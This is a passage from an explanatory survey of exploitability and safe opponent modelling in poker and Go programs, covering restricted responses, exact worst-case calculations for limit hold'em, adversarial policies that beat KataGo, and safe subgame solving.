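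One defence is to watch for changes in the opponent's play. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* compares each new batch of games with the earlier ones. If the frequency of any move has changed significantly, the player discards the old data and returns to the equilibrium mix. In one test, the opponent played rock 80% of the time for 1,000 games and then scissors 80% of the time. Someone who always played paper would go from winning 0.7 points per game to losing 0.7. The method recovered much faster with change detection than without it. But each batch contained 256 games, long enough to lose about 180 points at that rate before reacting.

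*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes starting with an equilibrium strategy and exploiting the opponent only if a statistical test shows that they are departing from theirs. This keeps a player from reacting to random variation in the opponent's play, but it doesn't protect against an opponent who deliberately plays badly at first to set a trap, because that play really does depart from equilibrium.

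Safe Policy Selection, McCracken and Bowling's method, handles deception better. In the example above, the opponent's 200 rocks against the equilibrium mix don't raise the player's allowance beyond the small top-ups, so the opponent would have to lose enough to cover any larger risk before the player took it.

### Checking the strategy before playing it

A player can also avoid relying on the model for safety at all. In the method Li and Huang propose, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, the model only suggests strategies. The player computes the exploitability of each one before using it:

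1. Look for departures from equilibrium. The player groups similar situations, counts the opponent's actions in each group, and puts a confidence sequence around each frequency. This is a range that remains valid however often the player checks it. In Leduc hold'em, the miniature poker game, the player tracks 30 frequencies with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. A departure counts only if the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
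2. Build a conservative model. The model is the equilibrium strategy plus the smallest departures that fit the data. If an equilibrium player would fold 10% of the time and the range for this opponent runs from 28% to 52%, the model folds 28% of the time.
3. Compute a restricted response to this model for some value of p.
4. Find the opponent who does the most damage to the finished strategy in the original game. If that opponent could take more than the budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, discard the strategy and try a lower p.

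The player repeats this at six points in an 800-hand match and raises p by at most two steps each time. In Leduc, computing the response takes 6.6 seconds and the final check takes about 3 milliseconds. The check doesn't use the model, so the budget holds even if the model is wrong.

Against 24 opponents that the player had to model during the match, the full method was winning 0.209 chips per hand by the end, compared with 0.034 for an all-or-nothing rule. That rule plays the equilibrium strategy until occasional trial hands show that exploiting a weakness is profitable, then switches to a full best response. Mixing in full best responses at random won slightly more than the full method, but at 13.6 times the budget.

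But the all-or-nothing rule is a weak baseline. A player with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have won 1.169 chips per hand. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 won 0.193 and also happened to stay within the budget. So most of the gain came from using restricted responses at all, and the check mainly added the guarantee.

Li and Huang also tested the system against three opponents who changed their play during the match. One computed a new best response whenever the system changed strategy. Another, a pool shark, showed a clear weakness and then played the best response to the system's attempt to exploit it. The third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before departing from it. Over 36,000 hands in three small games, the system's expected loss never exceeded its computed exploitability by more than a small numerical tolerance. This follows from the definition of exploitability,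 so the result mainly confirms that the system was programmed correctly. A comparison with the same system without a budget is more informative. In Leduc, the pool shark won 1.25 chips per hand from the version without a budget and 0.009 from the version with one.

The exact check requires a game small enough to search completely, which rules out full-size hold'em. Confirming a departure is also slow. It takes around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent chooses an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provided only 40 to 155 per group. Li and Huang ran longer matches against 12 opponents whose errors were spread over many decisions. The player began to exploit one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, a best response could have won about 1.3 chips per hand from the blunders of three opponents. The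 player won nothing extra from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

### Caution without an exact check

Another approach is to train caution into the player in advance. Caen and colleagues do this with StratFormer, a neural network that reads the history of a match and chooses the next action. In the first phase of training, the network learns to predict opponents' actions while an equilibrium strategy does the playing. In the second, it learns to play, imitating a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy is

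λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − e/0.40)

where e is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an equilibrium opponent the weight is 0.35, and against anyone with an exploitability of 0.40 or more it is zero, so the network learns only the best response.

In Leduc, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player against 12 opponents it had not trained on. Most of this came from a gain of 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent, without whom the average falls to 0.041. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the 12, including by 0.171 against one who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. A player can therefore learn to predict opponents and still choose the wrong response.

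Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium player did. Caen and colleagues treat this as a sign of safety, but it is weak evidence about the worst case, since even a player who always chooses paper breaks even against the equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors. The training schedule also sets the learner's caution by how exploitable the opponent is, without accounting for how exploitable the learner is. This makes the learner least cautious against opponents who look easy to beat, and an opponent can fake that weakness. The researchers leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

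*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests such changes. Its player starts from a fixed strategy, the anchor, and has a limited budget for departing from it over a whole session. Each departure uses up an amount of the budget equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's action probabilities and the anchor's. The budget never refills, and once it runs out, the player returns to the anchor for good.

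At each decision, one trained model estimates the risk that departing from the anchor will lose more than a set amount. Another estimates how much future profit the player would give up by using the budget now. The player also compares the opponent's recent actions with their long-run habits, and returns to the anchor for as long as the two differ too much.

The table shows results from Leduc. Gains and losses are relative to the anchor, an approximate equilibrium strategy. Recovery is the number of hands the player needs to start winning again after the opponent changes.

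| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against worst opponent tested | Exploitability | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | More than 64 |
| Best response to the model | 0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 | 28.2 |
| Data biased response | 0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 | 26.8 |
| StratFormer | 0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 | 17.6 |
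| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 | 8.9 |

When the opponent set a trap and then switched, SafeAdapt-Poker recovered in 11.9 hands, compared with 27.4 for StratFormer and 41.7 for a player that only counted actions. Removing the budget limit raised the gain against weak opponents to 0.104 but lowered the result against the worst opponent to −0.092. When the best opportunities came late in a session, SafeAdapt-Poker still had enough budget for 78% of them if it estimated future profit, compared with 63% if it didn't. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, it won 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand more than the anchor on average, and 9.6 less against the worst opponent tested.

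The comparison probably makes SafeAdapt-Poker look somewhat better than it should. Changing p or the maximum trust lets restricted and data biased responses trade gain for protection, but the table shows only one setting of each. The exploitability figures also come from freezing the player at preselected moments, so they don't cover an opponent who plans around how the player adapts over a session.

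Hu and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any opponent. If the total payoff lies between −U and U, a budget of B keeps the player's expected payoff within U√(2B) of the anchor's. For B = 0.04, one of the budgets they list, the limit is 28% of U. By comparison, a Leduc player who only checks or folds loses at most the 1-chip ante, about 8% of the 13 chips a player can lose in a single hand. The proven limit is therefore too loose to be much use as a floor, so the case for the method's safety depends on how well the tested opponents represent the ones a player will meet.

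## Are programs that beat people harder to beat than people?

Several poker and Go programs have beaten professional players. For some of these programs, researchers have also searched for the opponent that would do best against them. Comparing the two results shows whether a program that outplays people also holds up in the worst case.

Most of these programs didn't model the people they beat. The poker programs aimed at equilibrium play, and the main Go program learned by playing against itself. So if one of them has a bad worst case, exploiting people usually isn't the cause.

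### Four poker programs

Researchers at the University of Alberta built Polaris to play two-player limit hold'em. Johanson, a member of the team, recounts its matches in his 2016 doctoral thesis. In July 2007, Polaris played four matches against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. In each match, the two men sat in separate rooms and each played 500 hands against his own copy of the program. The two rooms used the same cards with the seats reversed, so good cards for Laak were also good cards for the copy facing Eslami. A side had to finish more than 25 big blinds ahead to win a match. Polaris won one, tied one and lost two.

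The program's only win came with a deliberately aggressive, non-equilibrium strategy. Laak and Eslami found that strategy much harder to play against than the program's near-equilibrium one, even though the near-equilibrium strategy used an abstraction four times as large.

For a second event, in 2008, the team gave Polaris five strategies. One was near-equilibrium, and the team had computed the others by changing the payoffs, for example by paying the winner of a hand 7% extra. During a match, Polaris estimated how well each strategy would do against the opponent's recent play and switched to the best one. This is a limited form of opponent modelling, since Polaris could only choose among those five strategies. It faced seven specialists, two at a time, and won three matches, lost two and tied one. No program had beaten professionals in a serious poker match before.

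Luck still has a large effect on matches this short. The six results average 33 mb/h in Polaris's favour, with a margin of error of about 67. Johanson later removed much of the luck by using all the players' cards and Polaris's known strategies to estimate what each hand was worth on average. With this adjustment, Polaris is ahead by 61 mb/h over the five matches with complete records, with a margin of error of about 27. It is also ahead in all four matches of 2007, including the two it lost.

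Cepheus, which the Alberta group completed in 2015, plays the same game without any abstraction. The group ran a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation on 4,800 processor cores, using about 900 years of processor time. They calculated that the resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mb/h, so they didn't need a match against professionals to show that it is hard to beat. Even someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for a lifetime, or about 60 million hands, couldn't be 95% confident of finishing ahead.

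No-limit hold'em is far larger than limit hold'em, because players can bet any number of chips they have left. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) describes DeepStack, a program that plays it without storing a complete strategy. Before each decision, DeepStack solves the rest of the hand again, looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. To stay consistent with its earlier play, it tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand and how much the opponent should be able to win with each of theirs. It needs no information about how its opponent tends to play.

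Burch and Trevor Davis proved a limit on DeepStack's exploitability:

exploitability ≤ (d + 1) · k/√T + (2d + 1) · j · ε

Here d is the number of times the program re-solves the hand, T is the number of rounds of computation per re-solve, and ε is the error in the estimated values. The constants k and j depend on the game. More computation shrinks the first term but not the second, so errors in the estimated values limit the guarantee no matter how long the program computes.

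In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. The program won by 486 mb/h over 44,852 hands, with a margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack finished ahead of all eleven, and its lead over ten of them was too large to put down to luck. One of the eleven, Phil Laak, lost 212 mb/h.

In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading specialists at no-limit hold'em by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University and describe it in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018). Libratus started from a near-equilibrium strategy for an abstraction of the game. During play, it solved the later part of each hand in more detail, using a method designed not to raise its exploitability. Between sessions, it repaired its own strategy, without trying to exploit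 the professionals', by working out replies to bet sizes that they had often used but its abstraction had left out.

| Program | Game | Winnings from professionals (mb/h) | Exploitability (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | Limit | 33, or 61 with much of the luck removed | 227 to 264 for its five strategies |
| Cepheus | Limit | No match needed | 0.986 |
| DeepStack | No-limit | 486 | No exact figure |
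| Libratus | No-limit | 147 | No exact figure |

The two no-limit results don't show that DeepStack is stronger than Libratus. DeepStack played volunteers who described themselves as professionals, while Libratus played a few specialists for much longer.

### Exact worst cases in limit hold'em

The figures for Polaris come from a method that didn't exist when it played. The usual way to compute exploitability visits every state of the game, which for limit hold'em would take ten years at three billion states per second. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut this to 76 days on one processor, or about a day on 72 (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). Their program follows only the bets and the shared cards, which everyone can see, and evaluates all possible private hands together at each point. It also doesn't repeat the calculation for cards that differ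 only in suit when suit doesn't matter.

The researchers applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition, with their builders' permission. The table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, which won the knockout event.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mb/h) | Exploitability (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, knockout version | −3 | 135 |
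| Hyperborean, total winnings version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat three programs that were less exploitable than itself. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table, won the event that ranked programs by total winnings.

Professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mb/h. The least exploitable program in the table could lose more than two and a half times that. Polaris's five strategies could each lose between 227 and 264 mb/h, around four times Johanson's best estimate of what Polaris was winning from professionals. Switching between strategies doesn't raise the maximum above 264 mb/h, because Polaris plays every hand with one of the five.

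So a program can beat professionals and still have a much larger weakness than the ones it exploits in them. But finding that weakness requires knowing the program's strategy in detail. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without this knowledge is unlikely to win close to the full amount that the weakness allows.

Aggressive play didn't explain Polaris's exploitability. Two of its aggressive strategies were exploitable for 227 and 228 mb/h, slightly less than the 235 mb/h for the near-equilibrium strategy from the same abstraction. The researchers suggest that changing the payoffs may have hidden some of the errors the abstraction introduced.

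### How a finer abstraction can make things worse

A more detailed abstraction doesn't necessarily produce a safer strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, passing, which loses 0.1 points to each of the other three and ties with itself. The value of the full game is still zero, and a player can guarantee it by mixing rock, paper and scissors equally.

Suppose a computer can solve only smaller versions of this game. In the coarsest version, both players can only pass, so the solution is to pass every time. This strategy has an exploitability of 0.1 in the full game. A finer version adds rock and paper. Paper beats both rock and passing, so the new solution is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1 in the full game. The added detail has made the solution ten times as exploitable. Exploitability falls to zero only when scissors is added as well.

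In the finer version, the computer relies on the opponent not having scissors. A poker abstraction may similarly rely on the opponent never betting an unusual amount or telling apart hands that the abstraction treats as the same. A program that aims at equilibrium play can therefore depend on a false assumption about its opponents without modelling a particular person.

Earlier experiments in small poker games had sometimes found that a finer abstraction made the strategy dramatically more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em and didn't find it. For each of four ways of building an abstraction, larger abstractions produced less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns. This is reassuring for those methods, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for others.

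They did find that as the computer spent longer solving an abstraction, its strategy kept getting less exploitable within the abstraction. In the full game, the strategy's exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. This is overfitting again, but to the abstraction rather than to a model of the opponent.

### No-limit programs that do worse than folding

An exact calculation isn't feasible for no-limit hold'em, but researchers can build an opponent that is good at finding weaknesses and see how much it wins. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, call their version local best response. It has access to the target program's strategy and works as follows:

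1. At the start of a hand, treat all private cards the target could hold as equally likely.
2. Whenever the target acts, look up how often it would take that action with each possible hand, and update the probabilities using Bayes' rule.
3. For each bet under consideration, calculate the average winnings if the target either folds immediately or stays in, with no further bets from either side.
4. Choose the action with the highest average, or fold if none is above zero.

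When there is no earlier bet to match, the third step gives a bet of a chips into a pot of P chips the value

U(a) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

where f is the chance that the target folds and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips, the bet is 10, the target folds 40% of the time, and the bettor wins 30% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (6 − 7) = 3.4 chips, even though it loses money whenever the target stays in.

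This opponent plays by the ordinary rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability. A better opponent might win more.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the annual computer poker competition and a fifth that distinguished every possible set of cards but planned for only a few bet sizes. The table shows the most that local best response won from each, across several sets of allowed bets.

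| Target program | Winnings of local best response (mb/h) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Program with no card abstraction | 2,403 |

Even allowing for luck, each of the four competition programs would lose at least four times as much to its worst-case opponent as it would by always folding. Yet matches between the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mb/h, so nobody could have guessed the size of this weakness from the competition results. Act1 was the least exploitable in this test, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

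Most of the losses came from card abstraction. Local best response could win thousands of mb/h from the competition programs using bet sizes they were probably designed to handle. The program without card abstraction lost heavily only to bets it was not designed to handle.

These results don't show that programs can beat professionals and still do worse than folding, because the four programs' successes were against other programs. DeepStack is the better test case for that. Burch reports that local best response lost to DeepStack by between 383 and 775 mb/h in four versions of the test.

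That is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of earlier programs, but not that its exploitability is low. Local best response can lose badly even to an exploitable program. In one test, Lisý and Bowling limited local best response to the few bet sizes that the program without card abstraction was designed for. It lost 536 mb/h to that program, although an exact best response using the same bets would have won 90 mb/h.

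### The Go program that amateurs can beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Neither player has hidden information. The best programs have outplayed the best people for years. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines per move.

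In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved, and learned only from its own moves. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run this network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

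With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. At 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo overestimates the safety of its own stones when they form a large ring, and doesn't defend them until it is too late. Wang and colleagues found that the same approach works against other strong Go programs, and that a human expert can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. On their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they describe the method as simple enough for an amateur to repeat.

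This result is surprising because KataGo's training seems designed to prevent it. An idealised form of self-play leads in theory to an equilibrium strategy, but a program that plays only against itself learns about the positions its own style produces. If neither side tends to build such rings, the program has few chances to correct its misjudgment of them.

KataGo learned from its own games, so it had no human demonstrator's safety margin to give up. Its failure shows that a program can play far better than people on average and still lack the competence that people have in unusual positions.

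### Defences and new attacks

The weakness looks easy to fix, since people can explain it to beginners. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix it.

The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from positions that showed the weakness. The second took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its judgement from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

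| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| Example positions, up to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| More example positions, up to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| More example positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
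| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defence that used extra training worked against the attacks the program had trained on, but new adversaries then found variations. Most of these still used rings of stones, but changed the size of the rings or the stones inside them in ways that would make little difference to a person. The adversary in the third row found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

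The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. The adversary's share in the last row looks large because the researchers had trained their vision transformer only briefly.

The nine-round defence also came with a drop in strength in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original program won 66% of its games against the defended one. So the defended program beats the first adversary, which beats the original program, which beats the defended one. Anyone who chose between the two programs by playing them against each other would have picked the original, which loses to amateurs who know the method.

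Tseng and colleagues conclude that the choice of neural network doesn't cause the weakness, since the vision transformer has it too. They suspect self-play is the cause and suggest training against a wider range of opponents or updating the program while it plays. They cite another 2024 program with a mixed network design, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). KataGo ran on four ordinary graphics cards and won the first game (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). Shin won the last by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). His plan was to avoid fights and hold his territory, so the match is evidence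 about KataGo's ordinary strength, not its known weakness.

In August, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, described that kind of weakness on a livestream. He said people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and messy way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark agrees with what Tseng and colleagues found, but it is not a test, so their win rates from 2024 are much better evidence.

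### Are people any safer?

Nobody has measured a person's exploitability the way researchers have measured a program's. The adversary in Go needed many games against a copy of KataGo that never changed or got tired. Using local best response requires knowing what the target would do with every possible hand. No person could provide either, so a person's worst case may be just as bad but undiscovered.

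The matches do provide a lower limit on how exploitable the professionals were. Two-player poker has a value of zero when players take turns in each seat, so a player's average loss to one opponent is a minimum for that player's exploitability. The professionals who faced DeepStack were therefore exploitable by an average of at least 486 mb/h. Two of the eleven who completed their matches lost more than 1,000 mb/h, which is worse than folding every hand. DeepStack wasn't trying to exploit them, so an opponent who was might have won more.

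Those two results may exaggerate the players' weakness. Only the three best performers received prizes, so players who had fallen behind had little reason to play carefully. Still, professional skill clearly doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance.

Comparing the professionals with the competition programs, which could lose more than 3,000 mb/h, is unfair to the programs because their opponent could look up their strategies, while DeepStack had no information about how the professionals played. Both figures are lower limits from searches of very different quality, so they can't show whether people or programs are safer at no-limit hold'em.

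In limit hold'em, Cepheus is harder to beat than the specialists who faced Polaris, both on average and in the worst case. It would lose less than 1 mb/h to any opponent, while they were losing around 61. A program can therefore surpass people without doing worse than they do in the worst case, at least if its builders can solve the whole game.

In Go, Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that avoids measuring people directly. They call a program human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over at well-chosen moments, couldn't consistently and intentionally do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can make the correct defensive moves almost every time against the attacks they studied.

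KataGo's losses show that it has a weakness people don't share, but not that people are safer overall. The positions came from an adversary trained to beat KataGo, and one trained to beat a particular person would target different mistakes. Still, someone who loses to the same trick a few times will probably start to watch for it, while a program with a fixed network will keep losing to it until its developer retrains it.

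### When the worst case is hard to find

Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, makes a different objection, that exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is for an opponent to bring about the worst case. For example, a limit hold'em player who always raises is exploitable for 3,698 mb/h, almost five times the 750 mb/h for one who always folds. But almost anyone can win the full amount from the player who folds, while winning the full amount from the player who raises requires the right decision in every situation.

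Davis cites experiments by Kevin Waugh with strategies from many abstractions of Leduc hold'em. The correlation between a strategy's exploitability and its ranking was only 0.15 when Waugh ranked strategies by average winnings, and 0.30 when he repeatedly removed the weakest strategy. A measure that considered only opponents who play equilibrium strategies correlated far more strongly with the rankings, at 0.84 and 0.87.

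Trying to reduce exploitability can even make results worse. One method finds the least exploitable strategy within an abstraction by training it against an opponent that sees the full game. Davis reports that such strategies lose to the ordinary equilibrium strategy for the same abstraction. He suggests that they become too cautious, giving up actions that would profit against most opponents to limit losses against one that sees the full game.

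As an alternative, Davis proposes testing strategies against opponents who try to exploit them but have limited means. He calls such an opponent's rule for choosing replies a pretty-good response. If f(σ) is the reply to strategy σ, and w is the opponent's average winnings, the rule has to satisfy

w(σ, f(σ)) ≥ w(σ, f(σ′))

for every pair of strategies σ and σ′. In other words, the opponent never does better by mistaking one strategy for another. This is the same as choosing the best reply from a limited list. If the list contains one strategy, the test is an ordinary match, and if it contains every strategy, the test measures exploitability.

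Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors must either play rock half the time or play scissors half the time, and splits the other half evenly between the remaining two moves. A player who always chooses paper loses at most 0.25 per game to this opponent, compared with 1 to an unrestricted one. The 30/40/30 demonstrator loses at most 0.025, compared with 0.10. Davis also trained strategies for this kind of test, and in Leduc they did better than an equilibrium strategy against opponents who learned by sampling their play.

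Davis is right that exploitability doesn't predict the results of most matches. But Waugh's rankings came from matches between fixed strategies, none of which was designed to exploit the others. The rankings therefore can't show how a strategy would fare against someone who studies it, which is what exploitability is meant to describe.

Go also shows how quickly a hard-to-find weakness can become easy to use. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the first adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one high-end graphics processor. After that, a person could learn the method and use it without a computer. Measures based on the difficulty of finding a weakness, such as Davis's limited opponents or the compute shares in the table above, describe the risk before someone finds it, while exploitability describes how much the player can lose afterwards.

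Which measure matters more depends on how much opponents can learn about the player. The specialists who faced Polaris had 500 hands per match to study a program whose strategies were secret, so they probably couldn't exploit a weakness of around 250 mb/h. Anyone can download KataGo, however, and test it for as long as they like.

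## Can the demonstrators' own worst case serve as the floor?

In games as large as no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute a strategy that guarantees the game value, so no learner can meet that floor. A weaker requirement is that the learner's worst case should be no worse than the demonstrator's. Writing σ_D for the demonstrator's strategy and σ_L for the learner's, the condition is

ex(σ_L) ≤ ex(σ_D)

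This condition lets a researcher test whether a strategy keeps the demonstrator's safety margin. The game value cancels from both sides, so the test compares only two worst-case payoffs. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a method as "adaptation safe" if it meets the condition for every starting strategy.

All the starting strategies in the studies below came from computers, and most were approximate equilibria of simplified games. The mathematics would also work with a person's strategy, but none of these studies tested one, so applying their results to human demonstrators is an inference.

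In rock-paper-scissors, the 30/40/30 demonstrator does worst against someone who always plays scissors, losing 0.10 per game. A learner who notices this can switch to 43/23/33 and win 0.20 per game with the same exploitability. But this learner loses 0.10 per game to anyone who always plays rock or always plays paper, while the demonstrator beat the rock player and broke even with the paper player. So the condition limits the worst loss but doesn't preserve the demonstrator's result against each opponent. A rule that preserved every result would forbid any change here, because a strategy's payoffs against the three pure moves always sum to zero.

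### Improving one part of a strategy

In a large game, a learner can't recompute its whole strategy during play, but it can work out a better strategy for the part it has reached, called a subgame. In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a particular sequence of bets and shared cards. A chess player can solve the rest of the game from the current position alone. This approach fails in games with hidden information, as *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows with a game called Coin Toss.

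One player, the holder, sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays it. Selling gains the holder $0.50 on average if the coin is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails. If the holder plays the coin, the other player guesses which side it shows. The holder wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right. The guesser can also forfeit, which gives the holder $1. The game's value is zero, which the guesser secures by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%.

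Suppose the demonstrator guesses heads 50% of the time, guesses tails 25% and forfeits 25%. Holders have so far played three quarters of their heads and half of their tails, so 60% of the coins they play are heads. A learner who takes that figure as fixed will always guess heads, an approach Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving. Holders can respond by selling whenever the coin lands heads and playing whenever it lands tails, which earns them $0.75 on average, compared with at most $0.50 on average against the demonstrator.

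| Guesser's strategy | Holder's average from playing heads | Holder's average from playing tails | Guesser's average per guess against observed holders | Guesser's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always heads | −1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 75% heads, 25% tails | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% heads, 37.5% tails | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 25% heads, 75% tails | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |

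To be safe, the learner has to limit what the opponent can win with each hidden hand, however rarely that hand has turned up. Let V(I) be the most an opponent can win on average from the subgame onward if they enter it in information set I. The learner's new strategy must satisfy

V_L(I) ≤ V_D(I) for every I at the entrance

In Coin Toss, a holder who plays heads must average no more than 0, and one who plays tails no more than $0.50.

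Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough by working backwards from the entrance to the subgame. Before the subgame, the learner still plays as the demonstrator did. At each earlier decision, the opponent chooses among continuations that are worth no more to it than they were against the demonstrator. Where chance or the learner acts, the opponent's expected value is an average over such continuations. So the opponent can't win more in the whole game than it could against the demonstrator.

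A method called re-solving enforces the condition by changing the subgame so that the opponent can decline to enter and collect V_D(I) instead. If a strategy lets any hand win more than before, the opponent has a reason to enter with that hand. Re-solving can still return the demonstrator's own strategy, including its forfeits. Maxmargin, a later method, lowers the opponent's value at every entrance as much as it can, which produces the 62.5% mix in the table.

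The entrance condition is stricter than necessary. It rules out the 25/75 guess, which is unexploitable, because holders would then average $0.50 from playing heads. This is harmless because they can already get $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm's method, Reach, treats the difference as a gift and relaxes the limit by that amount. If several subgames could draw on the same gift, the learner has to divide it among them, or the total relaxation could exceed what the opponent gave up.

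### Usually safe without the guarantee

Brown and Sandholm measured exact exploitability in two shortened forms of no-limit hold'em, one ending after the flop (the first three shared cards) and the other after the turn (the fourth). The starting strategies came from abstractions. In the flop games, the finest abstraction sorted 1,286,792 information sets per betting sequence into 30,000 groups, and the coarsest into 200. The table shows three of their nine tests, in mb/h.

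| Method | Larger flop game, 2,000 groups | Larger flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 165.2 | 41.4 | 684.6 |
| Unsafe | 38.2 | 396.8 | 130.4 |
| Re-solving | 101.7 | 23.1 | 454.9 |
| Maxmargin | 77.9 | 19.5 | 427.6 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 72.2 | 18.8 | 424.4 |
| Estimated values, with refinements | 38.5 | 9.8 | 116.8 |

In eight of the nine tests, the unsafe method reduced exploitability more than any of the three safe methods shown. In the ninth, it raised exploitability almost tenfold. Anyone who had run only the other eight tests would have had good reason to choose the unsafe method.

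The last row of the table gives up the guarantee in a different way. The opponent's payoff for declining to enter is no longer V_D(I) but an estimate of what they could win against the best strategy available. Let σ\* be the least exploitable strategy the learner could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, and let Δ be the largest error in the estimates. For Maxmargin, Brown and Sandholm prove that

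ex(σ_L) ≤ ex(σ\*) + 2Δ

Poor estimates could make the learner more exploitable than the demonstrator. But estimating how much a good player wins can be much easier than playing well. In one flop game, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game gave an estimate of 35 mb/h for the second player's winnings under perfect play, when the true figure was about 37. The strategies from the same abstraction could lose 112 mb/h in the first seat and 21 in the second. Good estimates can therefore protect the learner better than the demonstrator's worst case does, but they don't guarantee that the learner will be no more exploitable than the demonstrator. Libratus, the program that beat four specialists in 2017, relied on such methods.

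### Exploiting an opponent within the inherited limit

A learner can also use the entrance condition as a budget for exploitation. In OX-Search, the method Ge and colleagues propose, the learner estimates the probability p̂(I) that the opponent has entered the subgame with each hidden hand. It then solves

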